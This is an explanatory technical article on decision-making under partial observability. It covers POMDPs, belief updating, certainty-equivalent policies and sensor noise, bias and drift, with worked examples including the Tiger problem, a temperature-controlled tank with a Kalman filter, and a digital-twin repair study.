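# Automating decisions when the state is only partly observed and the sensors are noisy

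## States, readings and policies

Decision-making under partial observability means choosing actions by rule when the available information about a situation is incomplete or wrong. Engineers call such a rule a policy. An airliner's collision-avoidance system follows a policy when it takes the approximate positions of nearby aircraft from their transponders and issues instructions to climb or descend. A fisheries agency also follows one when it uses a formula to turn this year's estimate of a fish stock into a catch quota, though a committee may apply the formula by hand.

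Designers compute many policies as if the true state were known. They work out the best action for each true position or stock size, but the policy then receives measured positions or estimated stock sizes. The policy can therefore fail even when the computation is correct, because the computation didn't account for errors in those inputs.

### Decisions when the state is in plain view

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of planning methods, uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail, brings coffee and tidies a laboratory. The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. For this robot, it consists of which of five rooms the robot is in, how tidy the lab is on a five-step scale, whether mail is waiting, whether the robot is holding mail, whether it is holding coffee, and whether someone has asked for coffee.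 Together these features give 400 possible states. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step, such as moving to the next room or picking up the mail. Actions can fail. A move might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave the robot where it was. Events outside the robot's control also change the state. In the example, new mail arrives with probability 0.2 in each step.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward R(s, a) is a number for how good or bad that action is in that state. A policy for an MDP gives an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. When the process has no fixed end, modellers usually multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k,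 for some discount factor γ below 1, so that the total stays finite.

The Markov assumption is that, once the present state is known, knowing the past does not improve predictions. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model rather than the world. For example, a car's position is a poor guide to where it will be in a second unless its speed is also known. A modeller who finds that the past matters can therefore add the relevant part of it to the state, but this creates a larger set of states to compute over.

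An MDP allows any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do, but assumes that the decision maker always knows the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the decision maker in an MDP as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". Work on machines that learn a policy by trial and error usually starts from the same assumption. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, keeps to it for six of its nine sections before taking up partly observed states.

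### When only readings are available

A *reading*, or observation, is what the sensors output. The office robot has a sensor for checking the mailbox. In the mailroom, it reads "mail" 92% of the time when the box contains mail and 5% of the time when the box is empty. Anywhere else in the building, it always reads "no mail". The sensor is therefore noisy in the mailroom and gives no information about the box elsewhere, although a "no mail" reading looks the same in both cases.

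That short list of percentages is an *observation model*. In general, an observation model gives the probability O(s′, a, o) of each reading o, given the action a just taken and the state s′ that followed. Adding a set of possible readings and an observation model to an MDP makes it a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kurniawati's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* uses the same six parts to describe a robot that crosses a grid without GPS and can find its position only near two radio beacons, with some error. The ordinary MDP is the special case in which the reading always equals the state. At the opposite extreme, every state gives the same reading, and the decision maker can do no better than fix a sequence of actions beforehand.

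A policy for a POMDP maps past readings and actions to the next action, because the decision maker does not know the true state. The outcome still depends on the true states. For example, if the mailbox is full but every reading taken from the hallway is "no mail", the person waiting for a letter still does not have it.

The framework is older than most of its uses in artificial intelligence. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström set out the general problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), published in a journal of mathematical analysis. Smallwood and Sondik then outlined an algorithm for problems with a limited number of steps left in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). Their example was machine maintenance, where the controller has to infer a machine's internal condition from its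 output. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman credit operations research with the approach in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, and the same three researchers' 1998 paper presented that work to readers in artificial intelligence and added a new algorithm.

### Doubt about the future, the present and the model

Three sorts of uncertainty meet in a problem like the robot's, and they call for different remedies.

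Uncertainty about the future comes from random events. For example, mail may or may not arrive in the next step, and no sensor in the mailroom can detect in advance whether it will. Both MDPs and POMDPs handle this uncertainty by averaging over the possible outcomes.

Uncertainty about the present comes from measurement error and from hidden variables, which are parts of the state that no sensor currently shows. For a robot in the hallway, the state of the mailbox is a hidden variable. The robot can reduce this uncertainty by taking another reading or going to the mailroom. The purpose of a POMDP is to represent this uncertainty.

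Uncertainty about the model is doubt about whether its probabilities and list of states are correct. For example, mail may arrive with probability 0.3 rather than 0.2, the sensor may give more false alarms than the manufacturer found, or the list of states may omit something that matters. Calibration and records of past operation can reduce this uncertainty, but a standard POMDP does not represent it, because it treats every probability in the model as exact.

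Other writers divide the subject differently. A textbook author's list, published by Stanford HAI (Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI), has a separate entry for how other people will respond. A modeller can often treat their response as another random event, but this becomes doubtful once they have a reason to mislead the sensor.

### What goes wrong with sensors

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement science, defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. During calibration the reference is a trusted standard, so the error is known. When the reference is the true value of the quantity being measured, the error is unknown. An operator therefore almost never knows the error of the reading on the screen, and at best knows how the errors were distributed when the instrument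 was last checked.

Averaging repeated readings reduces *random noise*, which differs from one reading to the next, but not *bias*. NPL, India's national measurement institute, defines instrumental bias as the average of repeated indications minus a reference value. Suppose a thermometer reads half a degree high and has noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts the noise's standard deviation to a tenth of a degree but leaves the half-degree bias unchanged.

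*Drift* is a bias that changes over time. JCGM's entry *instrumental drift* describes it as a continuous or stepwise change in the indication, caused by changes in the instrument and not in the thing measured. A calibration therefore goes out of date. A slowly drifting thermometer and a slowly warming room can produce the same record, so telling them apart requires a second instrument or some knowledge of the room.

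*Dropout* means that no reading arrives. If the gap is visible, the modeller can add "no reading" to the list of possible readings. The problem is worse when a default or stale value hides the gap, as with the "no mail" in the hallway.

*Deliberate tampering* differs from all of these because a person chooses the error. An attacker can pick the false reading and the timing that will do the most damage, whereas noise and drift occur regardless of how the policy will respond to a reading.

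Some sensor errors are easier than others to model in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Random noise goes straight into the observation model. An engineer can subtract a known bias, and can treat an unknown or drifting one as an extra hidden variable that the readings help to estimate. Tampering is hard to model because error rates measured during normal operation are a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

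### The belief and how to update it

Readings accumulate, so a policy that had to consult all of them would soon become unmanageable. The usual solution is to keep a *belief*, which is the probability of each possible state given all readings and actions so far. Kaelbling and colleagues object to keeping only the most likely state, though it would be simpler, because a good decision also depends on how unsure the decision maker is. A robot that is probably on the fourth floor but might be on the seventh may do well to read a sign before going further.

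After action a and reading o, the new belief b′ in a state s′ follows from the old belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The factor b(s) is the old probability of state s. Multiplying it by T(s, a, s′) and summing over every s gives the bracketed term, which is the predicted probability of s′ after the action but before the new reading is considered. The factor O(s′, a, o) weights this prediction by how likely the reading would be if s′ were the true state. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the total probability of the reading, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A procedure that repeats this step with each new reading is a *filter*.

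One step after the robot empties the mailbox, the prediction gives a probability of 0.2 that new mail is there. If the robot is still in the mailroom and the sensor reads "mail", the belief becomes 0.92 × 0.2 ÷ (0.92 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), which is 0.82. If it reads "no mail", the belief falls to 0.02. If the robot instead leaves right after emptying the mailbox and checks from elsewhere in the building, the sensor always reads "no mail", whether or not the box is full, so only the prediction changes the belief. After five steps and five such readings, the probability that mail is waiting has risen to 0.67, but a policy that treated those readings as true would keep the robot away from the mailroom.

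Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a properly computed belief contains all the information from past readings and actions that is relevant to the current state, so a policy can map beliefs to actions and ignore the rest of the record. The expected reward of an action is then the average of its rewards in each state, weighted by the probability that the belief assigns to that state. When the transition and observation models are correct, these probabilities match the true ones. The robot is therefore not rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state, although Kaelbling and colleagues admit that it can look that way.

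The filter's probabilities can be badly wrong if the model has the wrong error rates for the sensor. Suppose the mail sensor's real false-alarm rate is 20% and the model still has 5%. After the first "mail" reading, the filter computes a probability of 0.82 as before, but mail is there only about 53% of the time. The formula runs normally with the wrong rate, so the mistake can't be detected from the 0.82 alone.

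### The Tiger problem

Researchers often test ideas about POMDPs on a small example, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe in full. A tiger is behind one of two closed doors and a prize is behind the other, with each arrangement equally likely at the start. The decision maker has three actions: open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, and the growl seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. After a door opens, the tiger moves at random behind one of the two doors and the game continues, so earlier observations no longer help locate it.

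If the tiger's position were visible, this would be an MDP, and the obvious solution would be to open the other door every time and collect 10. The player would never listen, because listening carries a penalty and would reveal nothing new. In any model that treats the state as known, an action that only gathers information can never make up for its penalty.

With the tiger hidden, the belief starts at 0.5 for each side. Suppose the first growl comes from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction stays at 0.5, and the update gives

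0.85 × 0.5 ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

for the tiger being on the left. Opening the right door now would still mean a 15% chance of meeting it, which at these stakes is a losing bet on average. A second growl from the left gives

0.85 × 0.85 ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.97.

If the second growl had come from the right, it would have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5. Each growl multiplies the odds for its side by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, so the order makes no difference. The belief depends only on how many more growls came from one side than the other, so seven from the left and five from the right leave the same belief as two from the left alone.

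The step from 0.85 to 0.97 also relies on the observation model's assumption that the errors of the two growls are independent, given where the tiger is. Suppose instead that the only errors come from an echo, which in 15% of games puts every growl on the wrong side until a door opens. The second growl then always agrees with the first, so the correct belief stays at 0.85 however long the decision maker listens. A filter that assumes independent errors would still go to 0.97 after two growls that agree and above 0.99 after three.

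## Deciding whether readings can stand in for the state

Keeping a belief and computing a policy for it takes much more work than solving an MDP, so many designers compute the policy that would be best if the state were known, then run it on a single estimate of the state as if that estimate were exact. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. The estimate may be the average of a computed belief or just the latest reading. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) counts both as certainty equivalence because its definition allows any estimator.

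Treating sensor readings as the true state does not hurt performance in some problems, but in others it does worse than leaving the system alone. The reasons for failure differ enough that fixing one does not fix the rest.

### Reacting to noise

Suppose a controller has to hold a tank of liquid at a target temperature. Let x be the deviation from the target in degrees. Left alone, the deviation grows by a fifth in each step. The controller adds a correction u, and a random disturbance w with variance 1 arrives afterwards, so the next deviation is

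x′ = 1.2x + u + w.

The thermometer gives y = x + v, where v is random noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The aim is to keep the variance of x small, with no penalty for corrections.

If the controller knew x, the best rule would be u = −1.2x. This cancels the old deviation and leaves x′ = w, with variance 1. No rule can do better, because w arrives after the decision.

When the same rule uses the thermometer reading, u = −1.2y, so the correction equals −1.2x − 1.2v and the next deviation is w − 1.2v. Its variance is 1 + 1.44 × 4 = 6.76. The controller still cancels the true deviation, but it also shifts the tank's temperature by 1.2 times the thermometer's error.

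A weaker response lets in less of that error but leaves some of the deviation in place. For any rule u = −ky, the next deviation is (1.2 − k)x − kv + w. Once the process has settled down, the variance P is the same from one step to the next, so

P = (1.2 − k)²P + 4k² + 1, which gives P = (1 + 4k²) ÷ (1 − (1.2 − k)²).

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 4.8k² − 0.76k − 1.2 = 0. The positive solution is k = 0.585, and the variance is then 3.81. The formula for P holds only for k between 0.2 and 2.2. Outside that range the deviation grows without limit, so a controller that is too cautious, correcting by less than a fifth of the reading, cannot control the tank.

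The Kalman filter leads to the same response. It is the standard method for tracking the state of a linear system with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Before each reading it has a prediction of x, whose error has variance P. It then moves from the prediction towards the reading by a fraction K = P ÷ (P + 4), so it trusts the reading more when its own prediction is poor. The error that remains has variance 4K. One step later, this error has grown by the factor 1.2 and the new disturbance has joined it, so

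P = 1.44 × 4P ÷ (P + 4) + 1, or P² − 2.76P − 4 = 0.

The solution is P = 3.81, with K = 0.488. If the controller applies the original known-state rule to the filter's estimate, the correction cancels the whole estimated deviation. The filter's prediction for the next step is therefore always zero, and its next estimate is 0.488 times the next reading, y. This makes the correction −1.2 × 0.488y = −0.585y.

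The known-state rule uses the same multiplier, 1.2, whether the controller applies it to the raw reading or to the filtered estimate. The variance of the next deviation is 1 plus 1.44 times the variance of the estimate's error, which is 4 for the raw reading and 1.95 for the filtered one. In this problem, certainty equivalence fails badly with the latest reading as the estimate and is exactly right with the filter's estimate. The calculation assumes that the designer knows the noise variance, and a designer who misjudges it will compute the wrong response.

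The statistician W. Edwards Deming used an experiment with a funnel to show that adjusting a process can add to its variation. Suppose each item from a machine comes out at the machine's setting plus independent noise, and an operator moves the setting after every item to cancel the last error. Each new error is then the new noise minus the old noise, which has twice the variance of the errors if the operator had left the machine alone. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted the arithmetic but objected that such situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. The tank is more like the processes in those industries than the funnel, because its deviations persist and grow until something corrects them.

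Central banks face the same trade-off. *Monetary Policy Evaluation With Noisy Information* (Orphanides, 1998) studies rules that set the real interest rate according to inflation and the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustain. Statisticians revise their estimates of both for years. Orphanides compared the figures Federal Reserve staff had at the time of each decision between 1980 and 1992 with the figures available at the end of 1994, treating the later ones as the truth. Errors in the early inflation figures had a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points and no pattern over time. Errors in the output gap were larger and long-lasting, with about 91% of an error carrying over into the next half-year.

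With Orphanides' estimates, the best rule for exact data raises the real interest rate by about 2.6 points for each point of output gap, compared with 0.5 in the rule the economist John Taylor proposed to describe actual US policy. In a small model of the US economy, the stronger response seemed to keep inflation and output much steadier than they had actually been. When Orphanides added realistic errors to the data, the same rule did worse than the historical record. Rules designed to allow for the errors responded less, especially to the output gap, and the best of them did about as well as history. Orphanides admits that the comparison with history is rough, because the period includes a large one-off fall in inflation. Filtering the data first and then applying the stronger rule did better still. Unlike in the tank, the filter needed past figures as well as the latest ones, so no fixed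 discount on the current data could match it.

### When the likeliest state is not enough

In the tank, being a degree too hot is as bad as being a degree too cold, and small errors do little harm. Tiger has no small errors. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and the known-state policy for that state is to open the right door. The average result is

0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5.

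After two growls from the left the probability is 0.97, and opening the right door is worth

0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−100) = +6.7.

The most likely state is the same in both cases, so a policy that receives only that state must choose the same action in both, and that action will be wrong in one of them.

If p is the probability that a door is safe, opening it breaks even when 10p = 100(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.91. The payoffs set this threshold, regardless of the sensor's accuracy. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 10 instead of 100, opening a door after a single growl would be worth +7 on average, and acting on the most likely state would work well even with the same unreliable hearing.

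When the game continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less, the best policy Kaelbling and colleagues found is to listen until one side has produced two more growls than the other. Each pair of growls agrees with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and otherwise cancels, so a game takes about 2.7 rounds of listening on average. Including the penalty for listening, this policy averages about +4.0 per game, while opening a door after the first growl averages −7.5.

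### When different states look the same

Even a sensor that never makes an error can give the same reading in different states. For example, the office robot cannot tell from the hallway whether a mailbox is full or empty, and a more precise version of the same sensor would not help.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a small example of how much reward a policy can lose by looking only at the current reading. There are two states, two actions and one reading, which is the same in both states. In the first state, action A earns R and moves the system to the second state, while action B loses R and leaves the system where it is. In the second state, B earns R and moves the system back to the first, while A loses R and leaves the system where it is.

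A decision maker that knows the state earns R at every step, for a discounted total of R ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A *memoryless* policy, which maps the current reading to an action, sees the same reading at every step, so it must always choose A or always choose B. At best it starts in the right state, earns R once, and then loses R at every later step, for a total of R − γR ÷ (1 − γ). The gap between the two totals is 2γR ÷ (1 − γ), which grows without limit as R increases.

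For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the known-state policy is worth 10 and the best fixed action is worth −8. Choosing between A and B by coin toss at each step is worth 0, because the gains and losses cancel on average. Alternating between A and B is worth 10 if the first action is right. If the first action is wrong, the system stays put and every later action is right, so the total is 8. Alternating therefore achieves nearly all of the known-state policy's value without using the sensor, and it needs only one bit of memory to record the last action.

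"Arbitrarily large" is slightly misleading here, because raising R scales up every number in the problem, including the gains. But the loss is severe at any scale. With γ = 0.9, the fixed action falls short of the best possible total by 90% of the gap between the best and worst totals. Singh and colleagues concluded that designers cannot count on performance declining gradually as readings become less complete, because confusing just two states can be enough to ruin a policy.

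Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, qualified these results by pointing out that they describe the worst case, and tried memoryless policies on test problems from other researchers' work. In one grid world, the decision maker sees only which of the eight neighbouring squares are blocked. The best memoryless policy needed 416 steps in total to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, against 404 with the position known. In a second grid, the only readings outside the two end squares are whether there is a wall immediately to the left and to the right, and the best memoryless policy earned 0.024 per step. Three squares share one reading, and one of them is next to a penalty square. The action that is safe beside the penalty makes the decision maker bump repeatedly into a wall in another of the three. Adding the previous reading raised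 the reward to 0.112 per step, and adding a further one brought no improvement.

Policies with more memory did not always perform better. In an office world with 89 states and readings that were correct 70% of the time, a memoryless policy reached the goal in 77% of trials, while an approximate belief-based policy reached it in 45%. The approximation caused the shortfall, since an exactly optimal belief-based policy can never do worse than a memoryless one.

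More recent evidence is also mixed. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (Van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) cites a large benchmark by Cohen and Parmentier in which memoryless policies came within 20% of the best achievable value in 60% of the problems. It also notes that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, how well a memoryless policy performs depends on whether states that share a reading need different actions. Many squares in the first grid look alike, but the same move is right or nearly right in most of them.

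### When information has a price

The known-state policy for Tiger never listens, and giving it a better estimate of the state does not change this. A certainty-equivalent policy chooses only actions that are best in some known state, and an action that only provides information is never best when the state is known. Bozkurt and colleagues give the general case, in which a decision maker can pay to see the true state before acting. A certainty-equivalent policy will never pay, however low the price, so a policy that sometimes pays may do better.

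In the tank example, such a policy misses the chance to reduce losses by taking better measurements. Suppose the controller could buy an exact laboratory measurement at any time. This would reduce the variance of the next deviation from 3.81, the value with the Kalman filter alone, to 1. If the operator's loss is the squared deviation, the measurement reduces the expected loss by 2.81 in the next step and by a little more in later steps, because the filter's predictions also improve for a while. The rule u = −1.2x doesn't include a decision about when to buy the measurement, whichever estimate of x is used.

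Ordinary actions also produce information. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that learns it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. A good policy for a partly observed state weighs this information along with the reward, while a policy that assumes the state is known ignores it. Ignoring it does no harm where no action changes what the sensors will show. This is true of the tank as long as the thermometer reports at every step, whatever the controller does.

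### When certainty equivalence is exact

The tank meets all the conditions under which the shortcut is exactly right:

- the next state and the reading are linear functions of the current state, plus noise;
- the cost is quadratic, so that an error twice as large costs four times as much;
- the noise is Gaussian;
- the designer knows the model, including the noise variances.

Control theorists call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, problem. The best policy is to compute the mean of the belief with a Kalman filter and apply the known-state rule to that mean.

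A short calculation explains why nothing more is needed. Suppose the belief about x has average m and variance V. After a correction u, the expected squared deviation is

(1.2m + u)² + 1.44V + 1.

The uncertainty V makes the outcome worse, but through a term that u cannot change, so the best correction is −1.2m however large V is. Linearity matters because a correction then shifts the true state and the estimate by the same amount, so u does not affect the accuracy of the next estimate.

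A closely related result, the *separation principle*, states that optimal control and state estimation "can be decoupled in certain cases" (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011, *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*). In those cases, one team can design the filter and another the control rule, and the combination is still optimal. Georgiou and Lindquist warn that a rigorous proof is harder than it looks, because the control affects later readings and the readings determine the control. Some early treatments overlooked that a nonlinear control rule makes the signals in the system non-Gaussian.

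The Gaussian condition is the least essential of the four. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves the separation principle for starting states with any distribution, and attributes the result to the linear dynamics, linear readings and quadratic cost. The filter is simple in the Gaussian case, but otherwise it has to track a second quantity alongside the estimate. *A Separation Principle for Conditional Mean-Field Type Linear Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2025) extends the principle to a new class of systems, but still describes the range of systems for which it works as "rather limited".

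The cost condition is easy to break. Suppose the tank is unchanged, but each degree above the target costs nine times as much as each degree below, because heat spoils the product. The best policy now aims far enough below the target that the chance of ending up too hot is 1 in 10, the point at which aiming slightly lower no longer reduces the expected cost. If the temperature is known, the next deviation has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the right aim is 1.28 degrees below target. With the Kalman filter, the standard deviation is 1.95 degrees, and the right aim is 2.5 degrees below. A designer who puts the filter's estimate into the known-state rule keeps the 1.28-degree margin, and the tank ends up too hot in about 26% of steps. This happens even though the dynamics are still linear, the noise is still Gaussian and the filter is still correct, because the 1.28-degree margin doesn't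 allow for the error in the filter's estimate.

Nonlinear dynamics cause another problem. A fish stock's growth at its average estimated size generally differs from its average growth over all the sizes it might have, which matters when an agency sets quotas. The average of a belief may also be an impossible state. If a robot is equally likely to be on the fourth or seventh floor, the average is floor five and a half, which doesn't exist.

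The conditions also fail when the model is unknown, even if the real system is linear. If the designer doesn't know that the tank's growth factor is 1.2, the factor becomes a hidden part of the state. The next deviation then depends on the product of the factor and the current deviation, both hidden, so the problem is no longer linear. Deliberately varying the correction could help to reveal the factor. A controller built on a filter can also be fragile when its model is only slightly wrong.

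When the exact conditions don't hold, treating the latest reading as the state can raise costs. Bozkurt and colleagues derive an upper bound on the increase for problems in which the costs and the next state change smoothly with the current state. If every reading lies within a distance r of the true state, the resulting cost is at most 2rL above that of the best possible policy, so halving the sensor error halves the bound. The constant L depends on how sharply the costs, the dynamics and the value of the known-state problem change with the state, and it grows with the number of steps left.

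The result also covers a sensor that is usually good but occasionally bad. If its error is at most r when good and at most R when bad, and the probability of a bad reading is at most p, then (1 − p)r + pR replaces r. A thermometer that is normally within 0.1 degrees but may be 10 degrees off in 1% of readings has an effective error of about 0.2 degrees, roughly half of it from the rare faults. The limit p must hold whatever happened before, so the result does not cover a sensor that fails and then stays broken.

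A bound of this kind can be informative for the tank. For a single decision in Tiger, however, the bound is 110, the full difference in payoff between the prize and the tiger, so it excludes nothing. Tiger's two states have no intermediate positions over which the payoff could change gradually.

### Acting on labels in a digital twin

*Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) uses simulation to measure several of these failures together in a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside a physical system on live data. The twin is always in one of four regimes: healthy, a noisy sensor, a drifting sensor, or a physical system that no longer behaves as modelled. The decision maker can leave the twin alone or choose one of five repairs. Leaving a healthy twin alone earns 1 per step, and repairing it loses 0.1 to 0.5.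 The right repair for a fault earns a positive reward and usually works at the first or second attempt.

A classifier labels the regime from the twin's errors. It is right more than 99% of the time for the healthy and drifting regimes and about 80% of the time for the changed plant. For the noisy sensor it is right only 21% of the time, and it labels nearly all the remaining cases healthy. Najafi and Mirzaei ran 1,000 simulations of each policy, each lasting 20 seconds:

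| Policy | Average reward | Time in the healthy regime |
|---|---|---|
| True regime known | 99.4 | 99.5% |
| Policy computed on beliefs | 93.9 | 94.0% |
| Repair after two matching fault labels in a row | 81.6 | 87.2% |
| Ranking rule on classified regimes | 72.9 | 81.2% |
| No repairs | 66.6 | 52.5% |

The ranking rule, which Najafi and Mirzaei describe as acting on a hard classification, gained only 6.3 points over doing nothing. That closed 19% of the gap between no repairs and perfect knowledge, compared with 83% for the belief-based policy. The ranking rule kept the twin healthy 81% of the time, so an operator who watched only the twin's health would have missed the problem. The rule chose the wrong action 64% of the time, often by repairing a healthy twin, and the penalties offset most of what it gained.

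The 72.9 figure is not a clean measure of certainty equivalence. The ranking rule averages recent labels, scores the repairs on five criteria without accounting for later steps, and then holds its choice for half a second, so its result reflects short-sighted planning and a slow response as well as overconfidence about the state. The rule that waits for two matching labels is a fairer comparison because it uses the same repairs as the known-state policy. Najafi and Mirzaei also tried acting on every fault label, which is closer still to pure certainty equivalence, but chose to wait for two because that gave the best results in a separate set of runs. On that evidence, running the known-state policy on labels scores at least 12 points lower than using beliefs, and the other 9 points of the ranking rule's shortfall have other causes.

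The belief-based policy does better with the same poor labels because it weighs them correctly. A healthy twin gets a wrong label only 0.5% of the time, so a "noisy sensor" label multiplies the odds of that fault, relative to health, by at least 42. A "healthy" label barely changes those odds, multiplying them by 0.79 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.8. The belief can therefore combine the evidence from two "noisy sensor" labels even when several "healthy" ones come between them, while the two-label rule restarts its count at each "healthy" label. The rule took 0.58 seconds on average to start the right repair for a noisy sensor, compared with 0.34 seconds for the belief-based policy.

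All of these results come from simulation, and the researchers set the rewards and the repair success rates by judgment. When they varied both, the ranking of the policies mostly stayed the same, but the size of the gaps between them depends on those choices.

### A short test for the shortcut

A designer who wants to run a known-state policy on readings can check five things first.

1. **The size of the noise.** Compute the Kalman filter's K, or its equivalent. If K is close to 1, filtering hardly changes the readings. With a noise variance of 0.04 instead of 4, the tank's K is 0.96, and the raw and filtered rules both give a variance of about 1.06.
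2. **The cost of being wrong.** Take a typical belief, not a favourable one, and average the payoff of the proposed action over all the states that are still possible. If waiting or a safer action has a higher average, the policy needs probabilities as well as a best guess.
3. **States that share a reading.** List them and compare their best actions. If the actions differ and the difference is expensive, add memory or another sensor.
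4. **Actions that inform.** If the operator can request an inspection or a second measurement, the known-state policy will not do so, and a separate rule has to decide when it is worthwhile.
5. **The value of past readings.** Check in recorded data whether earlier readings improve predictions once the current reading and action are taken into account. If they do, the current reading is not the whole state.

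*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) tries to automate the fifth check. One model predicts the next reading from the current reading and action, and the score measures how much a second model reduces the remaining error by using two earlier readings and actions. Mysore added noise that carries over from step to step to 16 combinations of simulated control tasks and learning algorithms. The score rose with the strength of the carry-over in 7 of them, mostly walking and running tasks with many sensor values. It fell in 8, because in tasks with few sensor values the first model had already captured the pattern that the second was supposed to find. A high score is therefore a reason to add memory, which fully restored performance in a pole-balancing task, but a low score is only weak evidence that the current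 reading is enough.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, 2024) compares two estimates of how much reward will follow a reading. One averages the rewards that came later. The other adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next reading, which is valid only if that reading captures the state. The two can disagree, as in an example from Singh and colleagues where two starting points lead to the same middle reading, after which one path always gives a reward of 2 and the other gives no reward. The first estimate gives the starting points different values, but the second gives them the same value. Allen proves that the difference between the two estimates is zero in every Markov decision process (MDP) and almost always non-zero in a broad class of partly observed problems.

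Passing the fifth check does not make up for failing the first. Under the rule u = −0.585y, the tank's readings have no pattern over time, so earlier readings add nothing to a prediction. A log of those readings would pass the fifth check, yet switching to u = −1.2y would raise the variance from 3.81 to 6.76. Readings with a constant bias can also pass, because the bias does not change how predictable they are.

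## Measuring the sensor's error and deciding when to look again

A sensor with a constant bias can pass every check that uses only its own readings, so a designer needs evidence about its errors from another source. That evidence goes into the observation model.

### Building an observation model

The most informative method is to compare the sensor with a trusted reference instrument. For the tank of liquid, an engineer would take readings from the thermometer and a laboratory probe at the same moments. The average difference estimates the thermometer's bias, and the spread of the differences estimates its noise variance. With ten comparisons, the estimated variance falls between 0.3 and 2.1 times the true value 95% of the time. If the true variance is 4, the bias estimate has a standard error of 0.63 degrees, and reducing that to 0.2 degrees takes 100 comparisons. The comparisons should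 cover the temperatures at which the policy will run, because the error may change with temperature.

When the states are categories, the sensor's error can be measured by counting how often each reading occurs in each state. In *A Variance Analysis for POMDP Policy Evaluation*, Milani Fard, Pineau and Sun (2008) estimate the probability of a reading in a state by dividing the number of times it occurred there by the number of visits to that state. They used data from a trial with more than 4,000 depressed patients, treating a clinician's score as the true state and the patient's answers to an automated phone system as the noisy reading. That choice is debatable because clinicians also make errors, and any error in their scores ends up in the observation model.

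The engineer can estimate the noise variance without a reference by taking pairs of readings, each pair too close together for the temperature to change. Half the variance of the differences is the noise variance. But this misses any error the two readings share, such as bias or slow noise, because it cancels out. Suppose the thermometer's variance of 4 consists of 1 from fast electronic noise and 3 from an error that lasts about an hour. Readings taken a second apart would then give an estimate of about 1. Averaging also helps less when errors persist. If 90% of each error carries over to the next reading, averaging 100 readings reduces the error only about as much as averaging five independent ones.

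The remaining source is the log of past operation, to which the engineer can fit a model with hidden states. When the states and readings are categories, the usual method is *expectation-maximization*. It starts with guessed probabilities and uses them to compute how likely each hidden state was at each step of the log. It then counts the transitions and readings, weighted by those likelihoods, to update the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the probabilities barely change.

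For the tank, a shorter calculation is enough. From each reading y′, subtract what the previous reading y and correction u would predict:

e = y′ − 1.2y − u = w + v′ − 1.2v.

Each thermometer error v appears in two successive values of e with opposite signs, so the covariance between successive values is −1.2 times the noise variance. A covariance of −4.8 means a noise variance of 4. The variance of e is 10.76, and subtracting 2.44 × 4 leaves 1 as the variance of the random disturbances. This works without a reference if the growth factor of 1.2 is right and the errors are independent from step to step.

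We can't find the bias from the log in the same way. If the thermometer always reads b degrees too high, its readings follow the same equation as those of an unbiased thermometer in a tank that loses 0.2b degrees per step. To tell these two cases apart, we need a reference or independent knowledge of the heat loss, as we do with a drifting thermometer in a warming room.

The Tiger problem has a similar ambiguity. Two growls in the same game agree 74.5% of the time, which fits both hearing that is right 85% of the time and hearing that is wrong 85% of the time. Only opening a door shows which is true. With the echo that misplaces every growl in 15% of games, growls in the same game would always agree, so the log would fit perfect hearing.

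### What a wrong noise variance costs

The engineer can now work out how accurate the estimate has to be. Each rule below is the best one for the assumed noise variance, and the last column compares it with the best rule for the true variance.

| Assumed noise variance | True noise variance | Correction per degree read | Variance of the deviation | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.585 | 3.81 | none |
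| 16 | 4 | 0.453 | 4.12 | 8% |
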